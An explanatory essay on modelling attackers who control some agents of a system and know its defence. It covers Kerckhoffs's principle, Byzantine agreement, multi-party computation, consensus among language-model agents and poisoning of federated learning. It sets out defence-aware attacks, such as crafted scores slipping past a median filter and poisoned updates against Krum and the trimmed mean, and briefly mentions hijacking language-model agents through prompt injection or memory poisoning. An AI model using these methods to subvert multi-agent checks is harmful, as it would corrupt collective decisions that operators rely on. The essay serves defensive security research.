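# Attackers who control some agents and know the defence: how partial insider access is modelled and judged

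## Background: what an attacker controls, knows and can obtain

A threat model describes an attacker's goal, what it controls, what it knows and what resources it can use. Security researchers write one before testing a defence, because a claim that a system is secure means little without a description of the attacker. Some threat models concern a single target, such as one computer or one trained model. Others concern a partial insider, an attacker that controls some, but not all, of a system's many members.

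### Ten agents, two of them hostile

Suppose a company uses ten software agents to check invoices. Each agent reads an invoice and gives it a fraud score from 0 to 100. A coordinating program averages the scores and pays the invoice if the average is below 56. As a defence in case somebody hijacks an agent, the program discards any score more than 20 points from the median before averaging. A procedure like this, which turns many contributions into one result, is called an aggregation rule.

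An attacker submits a fraudulent invoice. It has hijacked two agents, so it dictates what they send and reads everything inside them. Its view is whatever it can observe through these two agents. The eight honest agents score the invoice 55, 56, 58, 58, 60, 60, 62 and 63.

In an unaware attack, the attacker does not know about the filter, so its obvious move is to send two zeros. The program discards both and averages the honest scores to 59, so the company does not pay. In a defence-aware attack, the attacker knows the 20-point rule and sends 41 twice. Both scores survive the filter, the average drops to 55.4 and the company pays. Both attacks use the same number of agents.

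An attacker who controls only one agent cannot succeed with any score. If the ninth honest agent scores the invoice 59, the lowest whole-number score that passes the filter is 39, which still leaves the average at 57.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences of machine-learning models. They argue that without a threat model, a defence is either impossible or trivially easy to falsify. The limits on capability matter as much as the capabilities granted, because an attacker who could rewrite the coordinating program would not need clever scores. They also hold that a tester must stay within the limits the defence states. By that standard, someone who beats the invoice filter with five hijacked agents has learned something useful about it but has not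 refuted a claim that it withstands two.

An attacker's spending is the part that papers most easily leave out. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, treats the cost of a successful attack as the best guide to how realistic it is. A reasonable attacker will use a cheaper route if there is one, which against the invoice system might be a phone call to the accounts department.

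### Three grants that papers merge

A threat model specifies what the attacker has at the start: control of some agents, knowledge of the defence's design, and possession of defender artefacts (things the defence produces or depends on, such as a filter, source code or model weights). These differ in how hard they are to obtain and in what they allow the attacker to do.

An attacker must gain control of each agent separately. For agents built on language models, *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) lists prompt injection (planting instructions in text the agent will read), impersonation and poisoning an agent's memory as ways to do this. In a system that anyone may join, the attacker can also enrol its own machines. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues,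 2025) describes the convention of treating all compromised nodes as colluding under one powerful adversary. It adds that the attacker's position in the network and access to shared memory also matter, so the number of hijacked agents alone can understate or overstate the threat.

Knowledge of the design is usually easier to obtain. An attacker can learn it from a published paper, a manual or a talkative former employee. A rule such as "discard anything more than 20 points from the median" is short enough to remember, and the defender cannot take that knowledge back.

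An attacker can obtain an artefact, such as the honest agents' model or last month's score log, only through a theft, a leak or a defender who hands out copies. The copy can become outdated when the defender replaces the original. During the Napoleonic war in Spain, for example, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida. The cipher gave him much more than a general idea of how the French wrote in code.

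Standard definitions merge what an attacker knows with what it can obtain. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the best-informed attacker as having full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. This treats the training data as knowledge, although the attacker would have to obtain a copy. One kind of access can also provide another. A hijacked agent receives whatever the defence sends to every member, so control can supply artefacts, and a stolen password is an artefact that gives control. In the invoice system, an attacker with a copy of the honest agents' model could run its invoice through the copy and learn roughly where the median will fall. Without the copy, it must guess from how its own two agents assess the invoice. If a paper grants every kind of access at once and the attack succeeds, a reader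 cannot tell which kind made it succeed.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the key

The practice of assuming that the attacker knows the design comes from military cryptography. The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for an army's cipher in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. The third is that two correspondents must be able to remember their key, the changeable setting they share, without notes and change it at will.

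Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to the physical parts of the system, its tables, codebooks and devices, and expressly excluded the key. His argument is about partial insiders, though he had no such term. If many officers carry the codebook, the army may lose it in any engagement that one of them fights in, even if none of them is a traitor. He condemned the code dictionary then in use in the French army for that reason alone. He was also warier about keys than his later reputation suggests. He wrote that the freedom to change them was essential, but that a commander would be wrong to count on it through a long campaign.

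Claude Shannon built the same assumption into a mathematical theory in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). His enemy knows every possible encryption and the probability of each key, but not which key is in use. Shannon recognised the objection that real enemies often know less, and replied in part that doubt about the system can count as part of the key. If the enemy cannot tell which of three ciphers is in use, for example, the choice of cipher is one more thing to guess. He also called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a system's owner must expect the enemy to find it out eventually. The short form, "the enemy knows the system", is now known as Shannon's maxim. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, concludes that every secret in a security system is a place where the system may break, so designers should keep secrets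 few and easy to replace.

Defenders can accept the principle because it exempts the key. In Shannon's account, the key is the only thing the legitimate receiver knows and the enemy does not, and a system with just one possible key has no secrecy. The invoice filter is such a system, because an attacker who has learned the 20-point rule knows as much about the filter as the company does.

Many machine-learning defences are in the same position, because a trained filter or detector is a fixed function with no part that its owner can quickly replace. Trained weights make a poor key by the two tests that Carlini and colleagues set for a legitimate secret. The defender must be able to generate a new secret efficiently after a leak, and an attacker who queries the system must learn nothing about the secret. Weights do badly on the first test, because replacing them means retraining, and often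 on the second. Randomness drawn afresh for each input can pass both. If the invoice program drew its cut-off at random from the whole numbers 11 to 20 each time, the attacker's best move would be to send 43 twice, which would succeed in six draws out of ten instead of always.

A few researchers have tried to give defences a proper key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) argues that defences neglect the cryptographic component and proposes a classifier containing a secret block. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) scrambles each image with a key before classification, but replacing the key means retraining the model, so it is not as easy to replace as a key should be. In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), the attacker knows the whole architecture except for one string of secret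 bits, and assigns probabilities to the possible strings much as Shannon's enemy does.

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) cites Kerckhoffs for the view that a system should stay secure even if all its information is public. This is stricter than Kerckhoffs's principle, which allows the key to stay secret. No cipher could remain secure if its key were public.

### White box, grey box, black box

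Machine-learning papers usually classify an attacker's knowledge as white-box, black-box or grey-box. In NIST's definitions, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attacker has little or none, though it may be able to submit inputs and see the answers. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls between the two. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box testing became the norm because it permits the strongest attacks and because researchers had begun to publish their models and defences openly.

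Papers disagree about what the labels black-box and grey-box mean. In a transfer attack, a common technique, the attacker builds a surrogate (a stand-in for the model it cannot see), works out an attack on the surrogate and tries it on the real target. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) classes this as black-box, and *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) as grey-box. In *Divided We Fall* (2025), a black-box attacker does not know that a defence exists, whereas Carlini and colleagues think it unreasonable to treat the defence algorithm as secret in any threat model, including black-box ones. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorts them on four separate scales: whether the attacker may query the target, how much each answer reveals, and the quality and quantity of the data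 the attacker starts with.

The white-, grey- and black-box labels have a more basic problem for a partial insider, because they describe access to one model. The invoice attacker sees everything inside two agents and nothing inside the other eight. If all ten run the same model, white-box access to two gives the attacker the weights of all ten, though not the others' messages or memory. If the eight run a different model, the two hijacked agents reveal much less. "Grey-box" fits both situations, and it doesn't specify how many agents the attacker controls or whether the attacker sees the honest agents' scores before sending its own. Papers on systems with many members call that last distinction full versus partial knowledge.

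A plain list describes an attacker's access better. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, lists what a defender may reveal or withhold: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data, the randomness used at test time and the right to submit queries. For a partial insider, one would fill in such a list once for the compromised agents and once for the honest ones.

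### The worst case, and the search for it

The argument for generous grants is short enough to write out, in notation that is this text's own. Let D be a defence, C what the attacker controls, and K everything it knows, copied artefacts included. Let A(C, K) be the set of attacks that someone with C and K can carry out. The worst-case loss is

V(D, C, K) = the maximum, over all attacks a in A(C, K), of E[loss(D, a)]

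where E averages over chance, such as a random cut-off. For the fraudulent invoice, set the loss at 1 if the company pays and 0 if it refuses. With the fixed cut-off of 20, V is 0 for an attacker with one agent and 1 for an attacker with two. With the random cut-off and two agents, V is 0.6.

Now give the attacker more, so that C grows to C′ or K grows to K′. Every attack in A(C, K) is still in A(C′, K′), because the attacker can let the extra agent behave honestly and leave the extra file unopened. A maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller, so V(D, C′, K′) ≥ V(D, C, K). It follows that a defence that holds against a lavishly equipped attacker holds against every poorer one. (D has to stay the same throughout. A defender who notices a theft and changes the filter has a new D.)

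Because V is a maximum, it reflects the best attack on this particular D, even one that an attacker who doesn't know the design could find only by luck. For example, anyone can send 41 twice. V therefore in effect assumes that the attacker knows the design, as in Kerckhoffs's principle. Extra knowledge enlarges the set A(C, K) when it concerns things that vary between occasions, such as the honest scores on today's invoice, because the attacker can then adapt its move to them.

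Testers can rarely compute V, so they try some attacks and report the worst damage they found, which is only a lower bound on V. The invoice system is small enough to show how loose this bound can be. Two hijacked agents can send 10,201 different pairs of whole-number scores, of which 78 get the fraudulent invoice paid. A tester who tries fifty pairs at random has about a 68 per cent chance of hitting none of those 78. The tester could then truthfully report that the filter withstood an attacker with two agents and full knowledge of the defence, even though the search for attacks was poor.

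Some published defences have looked strong because they were tested with weak attacks. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues distinguish a model's true risk from the risk measured with a particular attack, and call the gap "obscurity". They re-tested five published defences of image classifiers with a stronger search. PixelDefend's accuracy fell from 75 per cent, under attacks taken from its original evaluation, to below 10 per cent. A denoising defence fell from 75 per cent to zero. For adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, the new search showed only that accuracy was below the 47 per cent already measured. That result is encouraging, but it is only an upper bound, so the true accuracy could be lower.

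A successful attack by even a weak attacker shows that the defence fails, but a strong attacker's failure is only as informative as the search behind it. Random trials search poorly for rare faults. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million trials have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a fault that shows up once in a billion. Only an exhaustive check or a theorem bounds V from above. An exhaustive check is feasible for the 10,201 pairs in the invoice example, but NIST notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind that modern cryptography often relies on.

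### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Machine-learning papers call a defence-aware attack an "adaptive attack" because the attacker has adapted its method to the defence. But in cryptography, "adaptive corruption" means that the attacker chooses which parties to take over while the protocol is running, after seeing some of the messages, rather than before it starts, which is called "static corruption".

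When the attacker chooses which agents to hijack can decide the outcome. Suppose the company picks three of its ten agents at random for each invoice and lets the majority decide. An attacker who hijacked two agents beforehand gets both onto the panel one time in fifteen, while one who can wait for the draw and then hijack two of the three wins every time. Both attackers control two of the ten agents, and both may know the defence perfectly. To specify C, the threat model must therefore state when the attacker has to choose agents as well as how many it controls.

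## Corrupted parties in distributed protocols

The oldest exact model of a partial insider comes from work on reliable hardware. Engineers who cannot trust one computer run several and take a majority vote. The vote works only if all the working computers start from the same input, and a faulty component can prevent this by sending different values to different computers. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents this problem as a story about an army.

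A commander sends an order, attack or retreat, to his lieutenants, who can also send messages to one another. Some of the generals may be traitors, possibly including the commander. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the one he sent. Loyal generals follow the agreed algorithm, while traitors can do whatever they like and may work together. Only the message system limits them. Every message arrives intact, the receiver knows who sent it, and a general can tell when an expected message has not come. So a traitor can lie about what he heard but cannot pose as somebody else.

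### Why three generals are too few

The commander orders one lieutenant, Anna, to attack, and the other, Ben, tells her that he was ordered to retreat. If Ben is the traitor, the commander is loyal and Anna must attack. If the commander is the traitor, he has sent two different orders and Ben is telling the truth. Anna receives the same messages in both cases, so she must attack in both. By the same reasoning, Ben must retreat if he is ordered to retreat and hears that Anna was ordered to attack. So when the commander is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be suspicious of such informal reasoning and refer them to a rigorous proof in an earlier paper.

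The result extends to larger armies. If some algorithm let 3f generals withstand f traitors, three generals could each play the parts of f of them and so withstand one traitor, which is impossible. Agreement with unsigned messages therefore requires

n ≥ 3f + 1

where n is the number of generals and f the number of traitors.

Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, can withstand one traitor by relaying orders. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander sent him and takes the majority of the three values he ends up with. If one lieutenant lies, two true values outvote his false one. If the commander lies, the three loyal lieutenants exchange the orders he sent them, so they end up with the same three values and make the same choice. Withstanding more traitors takes more layers of relaying, and the number of messages rises steeply. With ten generals and three traitors,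 the algorithm can send 3,024 messages to settle one order. Lamport and colleagues accept this because less demanding methods restrict how a component may fail, for instance by assuming that it may stop but never answers wrongly. They think a designer who needs extremely high reliability cannot make such assumptions.

Suppose the ten invoice agents of the earlier example had no coordinating program and sent their scores to one another. By the formula, the generals' algorithm would ensure that every honest agent worked from the same ten scores, even with three traitors among them. It would not ensure that the scores were honest, so two hijacked agents could still get the fraudulent invoice paid by sending 41 to everybody.

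### What signatures change

If the generals sign their messages, so that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature and anybody can check it, three generals are enough. If the commander signs an order to attack for Anna and an order to retreat for Ben, they show each other the orders, see that the commander is a traitor and fall back on the same prearranged choice. Ben cannot invent an order, because he cannot sign as the commander. With signatures, the algorithm withstands any number of traitors, even if they share their keys and sign for one another.

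The one-third limit therefore depends on something the defender holds, the honest parties' signing keys. If an attacker steals a loyal general's key, that general counts as a traitor under the theorem, even if he behaves loyally.

### Reading a party and steering it

Cryptographers use a similar model for secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result, such as an average salary, from their private data without showing the data to one another. They call a compromised agent a corrupted party. In *Adaptively Secure Multi-party Computation* (1996), Canetti, Feige and colleagues describe a corrupted party as one that follows the attacker's instructions and whose knowledge all passes to the attacker. This is active, or Byzantine, corruption. In passive corruption, the attacker reads the party's state but lets it keep following the protocol.

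The attacker may know the whole protocol, but not the honest parties' inputs, keys or future random choices. A proof of security has to cover every attacker of the permitted kind, including one designed against that protocol. Cryptographers compare the protocol with an imaginary version in which all parties give their data to an incorruptible referee, who computes the answer and returns it. The protocol is secure if the attacker can achieve nothing more than it could with the referee. A corrupted party could also lie to the referee about its input, such as its salary, so the definition does not count such lies as a breach.

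### A committee of fifteen

Canetti and colleagues illustrate the difference between static and adaptive corruption with a dealer who splits a secret among a small random group and publishes the list of members. Recovering the secret requires every member's piece. A static attacker chooses which parties to corrupt in advance, so it almost never controls the whole group, while an adaptive attacker can read the list and corrupt everyone on it.

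Many large networks face the same problem because they leave decisions to a small committee. Suppose 1,000 parties draw 15 members at random and let the majority decide. An attacker that must choose 200 parties to corrupt before the draw can expect to hold three seats, and gets the eight needed for a majority in about 0.4 per cent of draws. If it can wait until the committee is known, it needs to corrupt only eight members to guarantee a majority.

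If the network draws a new committee for every decision, a static attacker has a 50 per cent chance of controlling at least one committee within about 175 decisions. If the 15-member committee runs an agreement protocol without signatures, it can withstand only four traitors, because withstanding five would require at least 16 members. The attacker then needs five seats, which it gets in about 16 per cent of draws. Larger committees lower these odds.

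A protocol can defend against the adaptive attacker by keeping each member's identity secret until that member sends a message. Each party uses a private key and a public random number to work out for itself whether it is a member, and a member attaches proof of this to its message. The attacker therefore learns who a member is only after the message has gone out. An attacker who corrupts parties before then has to choose them blindly, with the same odds as a static attacker. This defence works only if each member sends one message and then erases the key it signed with. Otherwise the attacker could corrupt eight members after the vote and sign a second, contradictory decision.

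Canetti and colleagues doubt that anyone can rely on erasure. People keep records of their passwords, and operating systems mark memory as free without wiping it. An adaptive attacker who corrupts such a party obtains its past data as well as its current data. The paper's main result is that secure computation is still possible with a special form of encryption. An ordinary encrypted message commits its sender to one content, which an attacker can check after seizing the sender's keys. In the special form, a dummy message can later pass as an encryption of either 0 or 1, and the security proof depends on this flexibility. Eighteen years later, *Adaptively Secure, Universally Composable, Multi-Party Computation in Constant Rounds* (Dachman-Soled, Katz and Rao, 2014) removed two further limits. Its protocol runs in a fixed number of rounds and withstands an active, adaptive attacker who may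 corrupt any number of parties, again without erasure.

### An attacker that moves

Static and adaptive attackers can usually corrupt only a limited number of parties over the whole run, and a corrupted party stays corrupted. Ostrovsky and Yung (1991), in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, dropped both conditions. Their attacker behaves like a virus in a computer network. It controls at most a fixed fraction of the machines in any one round, but it can move to other machines between rounds and may eventually have controlled all of them.

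Ostrovsky and Yung give the attacker a limited set of pebbles to place on machines. The attacker fully controls any machine under a pebble, and can read its memory and rewrite its program. It sees only the messages and memory contents of the machines it controls, and it sees what they receive in a round before deciding what they send. When the attacker lifts a pebble, the machine restarts with a clean copy of its program and fresh randomness. Without fresh randomness, an attacker who had already read the machine's future coin flips could predict everything the machine did.

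A mobile attacker, which moves from party to party, can collect enough shares over time to learn a secret. Suppose three parties share the secret number 7 as points on a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7. Their shares are 10, 13 and 16, the line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3. Any two shares determine the line and reveal the secret, but one alone does not. The attacker can take 10 from the first party today and 13 from the second tomorrow. To prevent this, the parties regularly add the heights of a random line through the origin to their shares. If that line rises by 4 per position, the shares become 14, 21 and 28, and the secret is still 7. The attacker now holds an old 10 and a new 21, from which it calculates a secret of −1. Real schemes do this arithmetic modulo a prime, so that an old share gives the attacker no help. The honest parties must erase their old shares, and Ostrovsky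 and Yung hold that no protection against a mobile attacker is possible without erasure.

The defence explicitly requires that someone detect infections as fast as the attacker spreads them, and that the restart mechanism be hardware the attacker cannot touch.

### Seven language-model agents

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, May 2026) applies this model to agents built on language models. The agents answer questions that have a definite right answer, and each exchanges messages only with its neighbours in a network. The paper uses an F-local bound, under which no reliable agent has more than F bad neighbours, instead of capping the total number of bad agents. If every agent talks to every other, this is the same as capping the total at F, but in a sparse network it can permit many more. In a ring of thirty agents, each linked to the two beside it,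 an attacker could control every third agent, ten in all, and no reliable agent would have more than one bad neighbour.

Bad agents here are either adversarial or faulty. Adversarial agents ignore the protocol and may send different messages to different neighbours. Faulty agents follow it but give wrong answers because their model is weak or has hallucinated. The reliable agents do not know which is which.

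In Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent answers the question and uses its own model to score its answer and its neighbours' answers for correctness. It discards up to F of the neighbours' answers that scored below its own, reads the rest and revises its answer. Lee and colleagues ran six such rounds. The network must be connected well enough that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. The ring fails this test. If the network meets this condition, no answer that a reliable agent keeps scores lower than the worst answer from a reliable agent, and the filtering never splits the network into isolated pieces.

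Neither property guarantees that the agents will agree or be right. With F = 3, agreement in the sense of the Byzantine generals problem would require ten agents. Lee and colleagues can use seven because they prove a weaker result. The scores also come from the agent's own model, so the first property is useful only to the extent that the model can recognise a wrong answer.

The experiments compared the method with CP-WBFT, an earlier one in which each agent reports its own confidence. These are the results for networks in which every agent talks to every other:

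| Mathematics test | Hostile agents, of seven | Honest majority right, new method | Honest majority right, CP-WBFT | Strong agents' accuracy before and after, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1 | 74.6% | 47.2% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 76.7% | 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 | 3 | 93.3% | 10% | 100% → 93% |

The first two tests also included two weak honest agents. In the third, all four honest agents ran GPT-5.6-sol. They had solved every problem correctly before communicating, so they would have done better to ignore their neighbours. Communication helped on MATH-500, where the weak agents' scores rose from 42 to 55 per cent.

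The comparison with CP-WBFT is lopsided. The hostile agents replayed a weak model's answer to an unrelated question and claimed complete confidence in it. This is a defence-aware attack on CP-WBFT, which relies on claimed confidence. The new method ignores such claims, and an answer to a different question is about the easiest kind for its scoring step to reject. The experiment did not test wrong answers written to score well. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one hostile behaviour. Their definition lets a traitor do anything, so the results give only a lower bound on the damage a traitor could cause.

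### Whether random agents break the theorems

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (April 2026), Chu argues that the guarantees of classical fault tolerance do not apply to agents built on language models. Chu's reason is that classical fault tolerance assumes deterministic, verifiable behaviour, whereas these agents are random and opaque and may turn bad gradually.

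The theorems about traitors assume only that there are not too many of them and, where the protocol uses signatures, that they lack the honest parties' keys. The theorems hold even if a traitor acts at random, conceals its reasoning or behaves loyally for a year first. Changing its behaviour gradually does not help a traitor defeat the Byzantine generals algorithm either, because the loyal generals can outvote traitors without knowing who they are.

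The theorems assume much more about honest parties, who must carry out the algorithm correctly and on time. Honest parties may still make random choices, and Ostrovsky and Yung's machines must. Determinism matters in replication, a common application in which several computers run the same service and compare results. As Lamport and colleagues note, majority voting assumes that all nonfaulty processors produce the same output. *Linearizability and State-Machine Replication* (2024) likewise requires replicated application code to be deterministic, and *Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication* (2016) calls this the traditional assumption. Nondeterminism was a problem before language models. Zhao, in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance for Nondeterministic Applications*, observes that all practical applications are nondeterministic to some degree, and classifies the common types so that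 a system can control them.

Whether the guarantees hold for language-model agents therefore depends largely on what runs the protocol. If ordinary code runs it and the model only supplies a value, such as a fraud score, the theorem applies, and the honest agents will all have the same list of scores, no matter how random the models' outputs are. If the model itself has to follow the protocol from a prompt, an honest agent that loses track of the steps counts as a traitor. Suppose an attacker controls two of ten agents, and each of the other eight independently makes such a mistake one time in five. The protocol can tolerate three traitors, and there will be more than three about half the time.

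Experiments support Chu's view of agents left to run a protocol by themselves. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked agents to agree on a number in which none of them had a stake. Even without a hostile agent they did not agree reliably, and larger groups did worse. Most failures were stalls and timeouts, and few were subtly corrupted values. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that prompted agents can fail well inside the n ≥ 3f + 1 limit. Wrapping the same agents in classical filters, however, restored agreement where every agent could reach every other, and improved it in sparser networks that met a connectivity condition.

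*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) does not prove that random agents need new methods of verification, although Chu also credits it with such a proof. It describes a system built from two classical parts, a standard broadcast protocol and an aggregation rule called the geometric median. Jo and Park prefer the geometric median to Krum, a rule from federated learning, because it tolerates slightly more bad inputs. The system assumes an honest majority. In a test on one question with eight honest evaluators, it chose a correct answer with up to six hostile evaluators and the attacker's answer with seven, which matches the theoretical limit.

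Another of Chu's objections is harder to answer: classical guarantees assume a fixed number of traitors, but compromise can spread through a network of agents. Classical work can handle a changing set of traitors, since Ostrovsky and Yung allow every machine to be compromised in turn. But they assume that the protocol's own messages cannot carry the virus that compromises machines, and they tightly restrict the form of those messages to ensure this. Agents that exchange ordinary language have no such protection, because text from a compromised agent can hijack the agent that reads it. The number of traitors then depends partly on what the traitors say, so a limit that held at the start of the protocol may not hold at the end.

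## Poisoned updates in federated learning

Protocols for the Byzantine generals problem give every honest party the same list of inputs, but they cannot detect false inputs. In federated learning, the members do not need to agree on a list, because a single trusted server collects a contribution from each member and combines them. An attacker who controls some members does damage by having them send false contributions.

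Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with its owners. Its uses include next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit rating at the Chinese bank WeBank, according to *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In each round of training, the server sends the current model to the members, called clients. Each client trains it a little further on its own data and sends back an update, which lists the resulting changes to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates with an aggregation rule, usually a plain average, and applies the result to the model. In cross-device systems, the clients are thousands to billions of phones or similar devices, and the server picks a small random sample each round. In cross-silo systems, the clients are at most about a hundred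 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, and all take part in every round.

Clients need the current parameters to train the model, so the server sends them to every client it selects, including compromised ones. The server sees neither the clients' data nor their training, so it can judge an update only by its numbers. An attacker can exploit this through data poisoning, by altering the data on a client and letting the app compute the update as usual, or through model poisoning, by writing the update directly. Model poisoning lets the attacker send any numbers but requires deeper control of the device. Most of the research below concerns untargeted attacks, which try to make the final model worse at everything.

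### One attacker among five clients

A real update contains thousands or millions of numbers, but one number is enough to show how the rules differ. Suppose four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6, which average 1.15. An attacker controls a fifth client and wants the result to be as low as possible. Under plain averaging, that one client can send −100 and bring the result down to −19.08 without the attacker knowing anything about the others.

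Yin, Chen and colleagues proposed the trimmed mean in 2018. For each parameter, the server sorts the values, discards the β largest and the β smallest, and averages the rest. With β = 1, it discards −100 and 1.6, and the remaining three values average 1.0. The result is the same if the attacker sends 0 or 0.8 instead of −100, so reading the honest updates would gain the attacker nothing as long as it already knows that a lower average is harmful. The server must set β at least as high as the number of attackers. If a second hostile client also sent −100 and β stayed at 1, one of the two values would survive the trimming and the result would be −24.25.

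Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed in 2017, selects one client's whole update and ignores the rest. It gives each update uᵢ a score:

s(i) = the sum of ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 other updates closest to uᵢ

Here n is the number of updates, f is the number of attackers the server allows for, and ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖ is the ordinary distance between two updates. Krum selects the update with the lowest score. With five clients and one attacker, each score uses the update's two nearest neighbours. The attacker's update of −100 scores over 20,000. Of the honest updates, 1.0 scores 0.08, 0.8 and 1.2 score 0.20 each, and 1.6 scores 0.52, so Krum selects 1.0.

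If the attacker sends 0.8 instead, two updates are at 0.8, each with a neighbour at distance zero. Both score 0.04, so Krum selects 0.8, the lowest result that any single value can produce. Anything from just above 0.6 up to 0.8 works, but 0.5 is too far from the group, and Krum selects 1.0 as before. An attacker who cannot see the honest updates therefore has to guess where the edge of the group lies.

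Krum and the trimmed mean both have theorems behind them, which Zhang and colleagues say require 2f + 2 < n for Krum and 2f + 1 < n for the trimmed mean, where f is the number of hostile clients and n is the total. In a large system, either rule therefore allows nearly half the clients to be hostile, compared with just under a third for agreement by unsigned messages. Both theorems also assume that all clients hold similar amounts of similar data, but people's phones differ in both the amount and the kind of data they hold. SecMAS, a defence for teams of language-model agents, reuses Krum's idea.

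### What knowledge is worth

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, measured how much an attacker gains from knowing more. In their main experiments, the attacker controls 20 of 100 clients. With partial knowledge, it sees only those clients' data and local models, while with full knowledge it sees every client's. In either case, it may or may not know the aggregation rule.

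Fang and colleagues argue that an attacker could plausibly know the aggregation rule, because a provider might publish it to win users' trust. They concede that full knowledge has "limited applicability in practice", since the data is spread across many separate devices, and use it to estimate an upper bound on the threat. They also favour the defender by assuming that the server has the exact number of hostile clients and sets β or f accordingly.

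In each round, the attacker works out whether honest training would raise or lower each parameter, and then pushes the other way. Formally, it chooses its updates to maximise

s · (w − w′)

where w is the model the server would have produced without the attack, w′ is the one it does produce, and s lists the honest directions as +1 or −1. Against the trimmed mean, the best move is to send values just beyond the most extreme honest ones. Against Krum, the attacker places one update as far off course as Krum will still accept and puts its other updates close beside it as company, much like the second 0.8 in the example. An attacker with partial knowledge does the same with a surrogate. It treats the updates that its own 20 clients would honestly have sent as a sample of everyone's.

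These error rates are for logistic regression, a simple classifier, on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. A range means that two experiments gave slightly different figures.

| Aggregation rule | No attack | Wrong rule assumed, partial knowledge | Rule known, partial knowledge | Rule known, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14% | 14% | 70–72% | 80% |
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 15% | 23–25% | 52% |
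| Median | 13% | 18% | 19–20% | 29% |

The median rule takes the middle value for each parameter. "Wrong rule assumed" means that the attacker designed its updates for Krum when the server used the trimmed mean or the median, or for the trimmed mean when the server used Krum.

Against Krum, the attack achieved nothing unless the attacker knew the aggregation rule. An attacker who knew it did almost as well using updates from only its own 20 clients as using those from all 100. Against the trimmed mean, seeing the honest updates helped the attacker more than knowing the rule. The honest updates were useless against the trimmed mean in the five-client example because the attacker already knew the harmful direction. A real model has thousands of parameters, and an attacker who can't see the honest updates has to guess the harmful direction for each. In a related test with a neural network, the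 partially informed attacker guessed about 76 per cent of them correctly. Each wrong guess pushes a parameter in the direction honest training would have moved it.

Full knowledge did not always give the attacker much advantage. On images of clothing, a neural network trained with the trimmed mean had an error rate of 26 per cent against the partially informed attacker and 28 per cent against the fully informed one. On images of tumour tissue, both error rates were 69 per cent. In those cases, controlling 20 clients gave the attacker almost all the knowledge it could use.

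The rules could have looked safe if they had been tested only against attacks designed without knowledge of them. When the compromised clients sent random noise or trained on wrongly labelled digits, the digit classifier's error rate stayed between 11 and 15 per cent under all three rules. The theorems still hold under the stronger attacks, but only because they describe how the error shrinks as data grows and ignore constant factors. Fang and colleagues point out that such a theorem does not distinguish an error of 1/√n from one of 100/√n.

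Fang and colleagues' phrase "upper bound" needs some care. The 80 per cent for Krum comes from one attack that relies on two shortcuts they call suboptimal, so it is only a lower bound on what a fully informed attacker could do. Their attack on the trimmed mean is provably the best for the objective above, but that objective concerns the model's movement in a single round, not its error at the end of training.

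They also tried to repair the aggregation rules by giving the server 100 labelled examples, so that it could reject updates that made the model worse on them. The better of their two filters brought the trimmed mean's error back to 12 per cent, but Krum's error under attack fell only to 58 per cent. The attacker in this test knew about the aggregation rule but not the new filter, so the 12 per cent result is little evidence of how the filter would perform against an attacker who knew about it.

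### Attackers who never communicate

The 20 compromised clients in these experiments share what they see and follow a common plan. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, consider that unrealistic, because the attacker would need to keep thousands of hijacked devices in contact without anyone noticing. In their model, each compromised client works alone and never communicates with the others. It sees its own data, the training code on its device and the successive models the server sends it, but does not know the aggregation rule.

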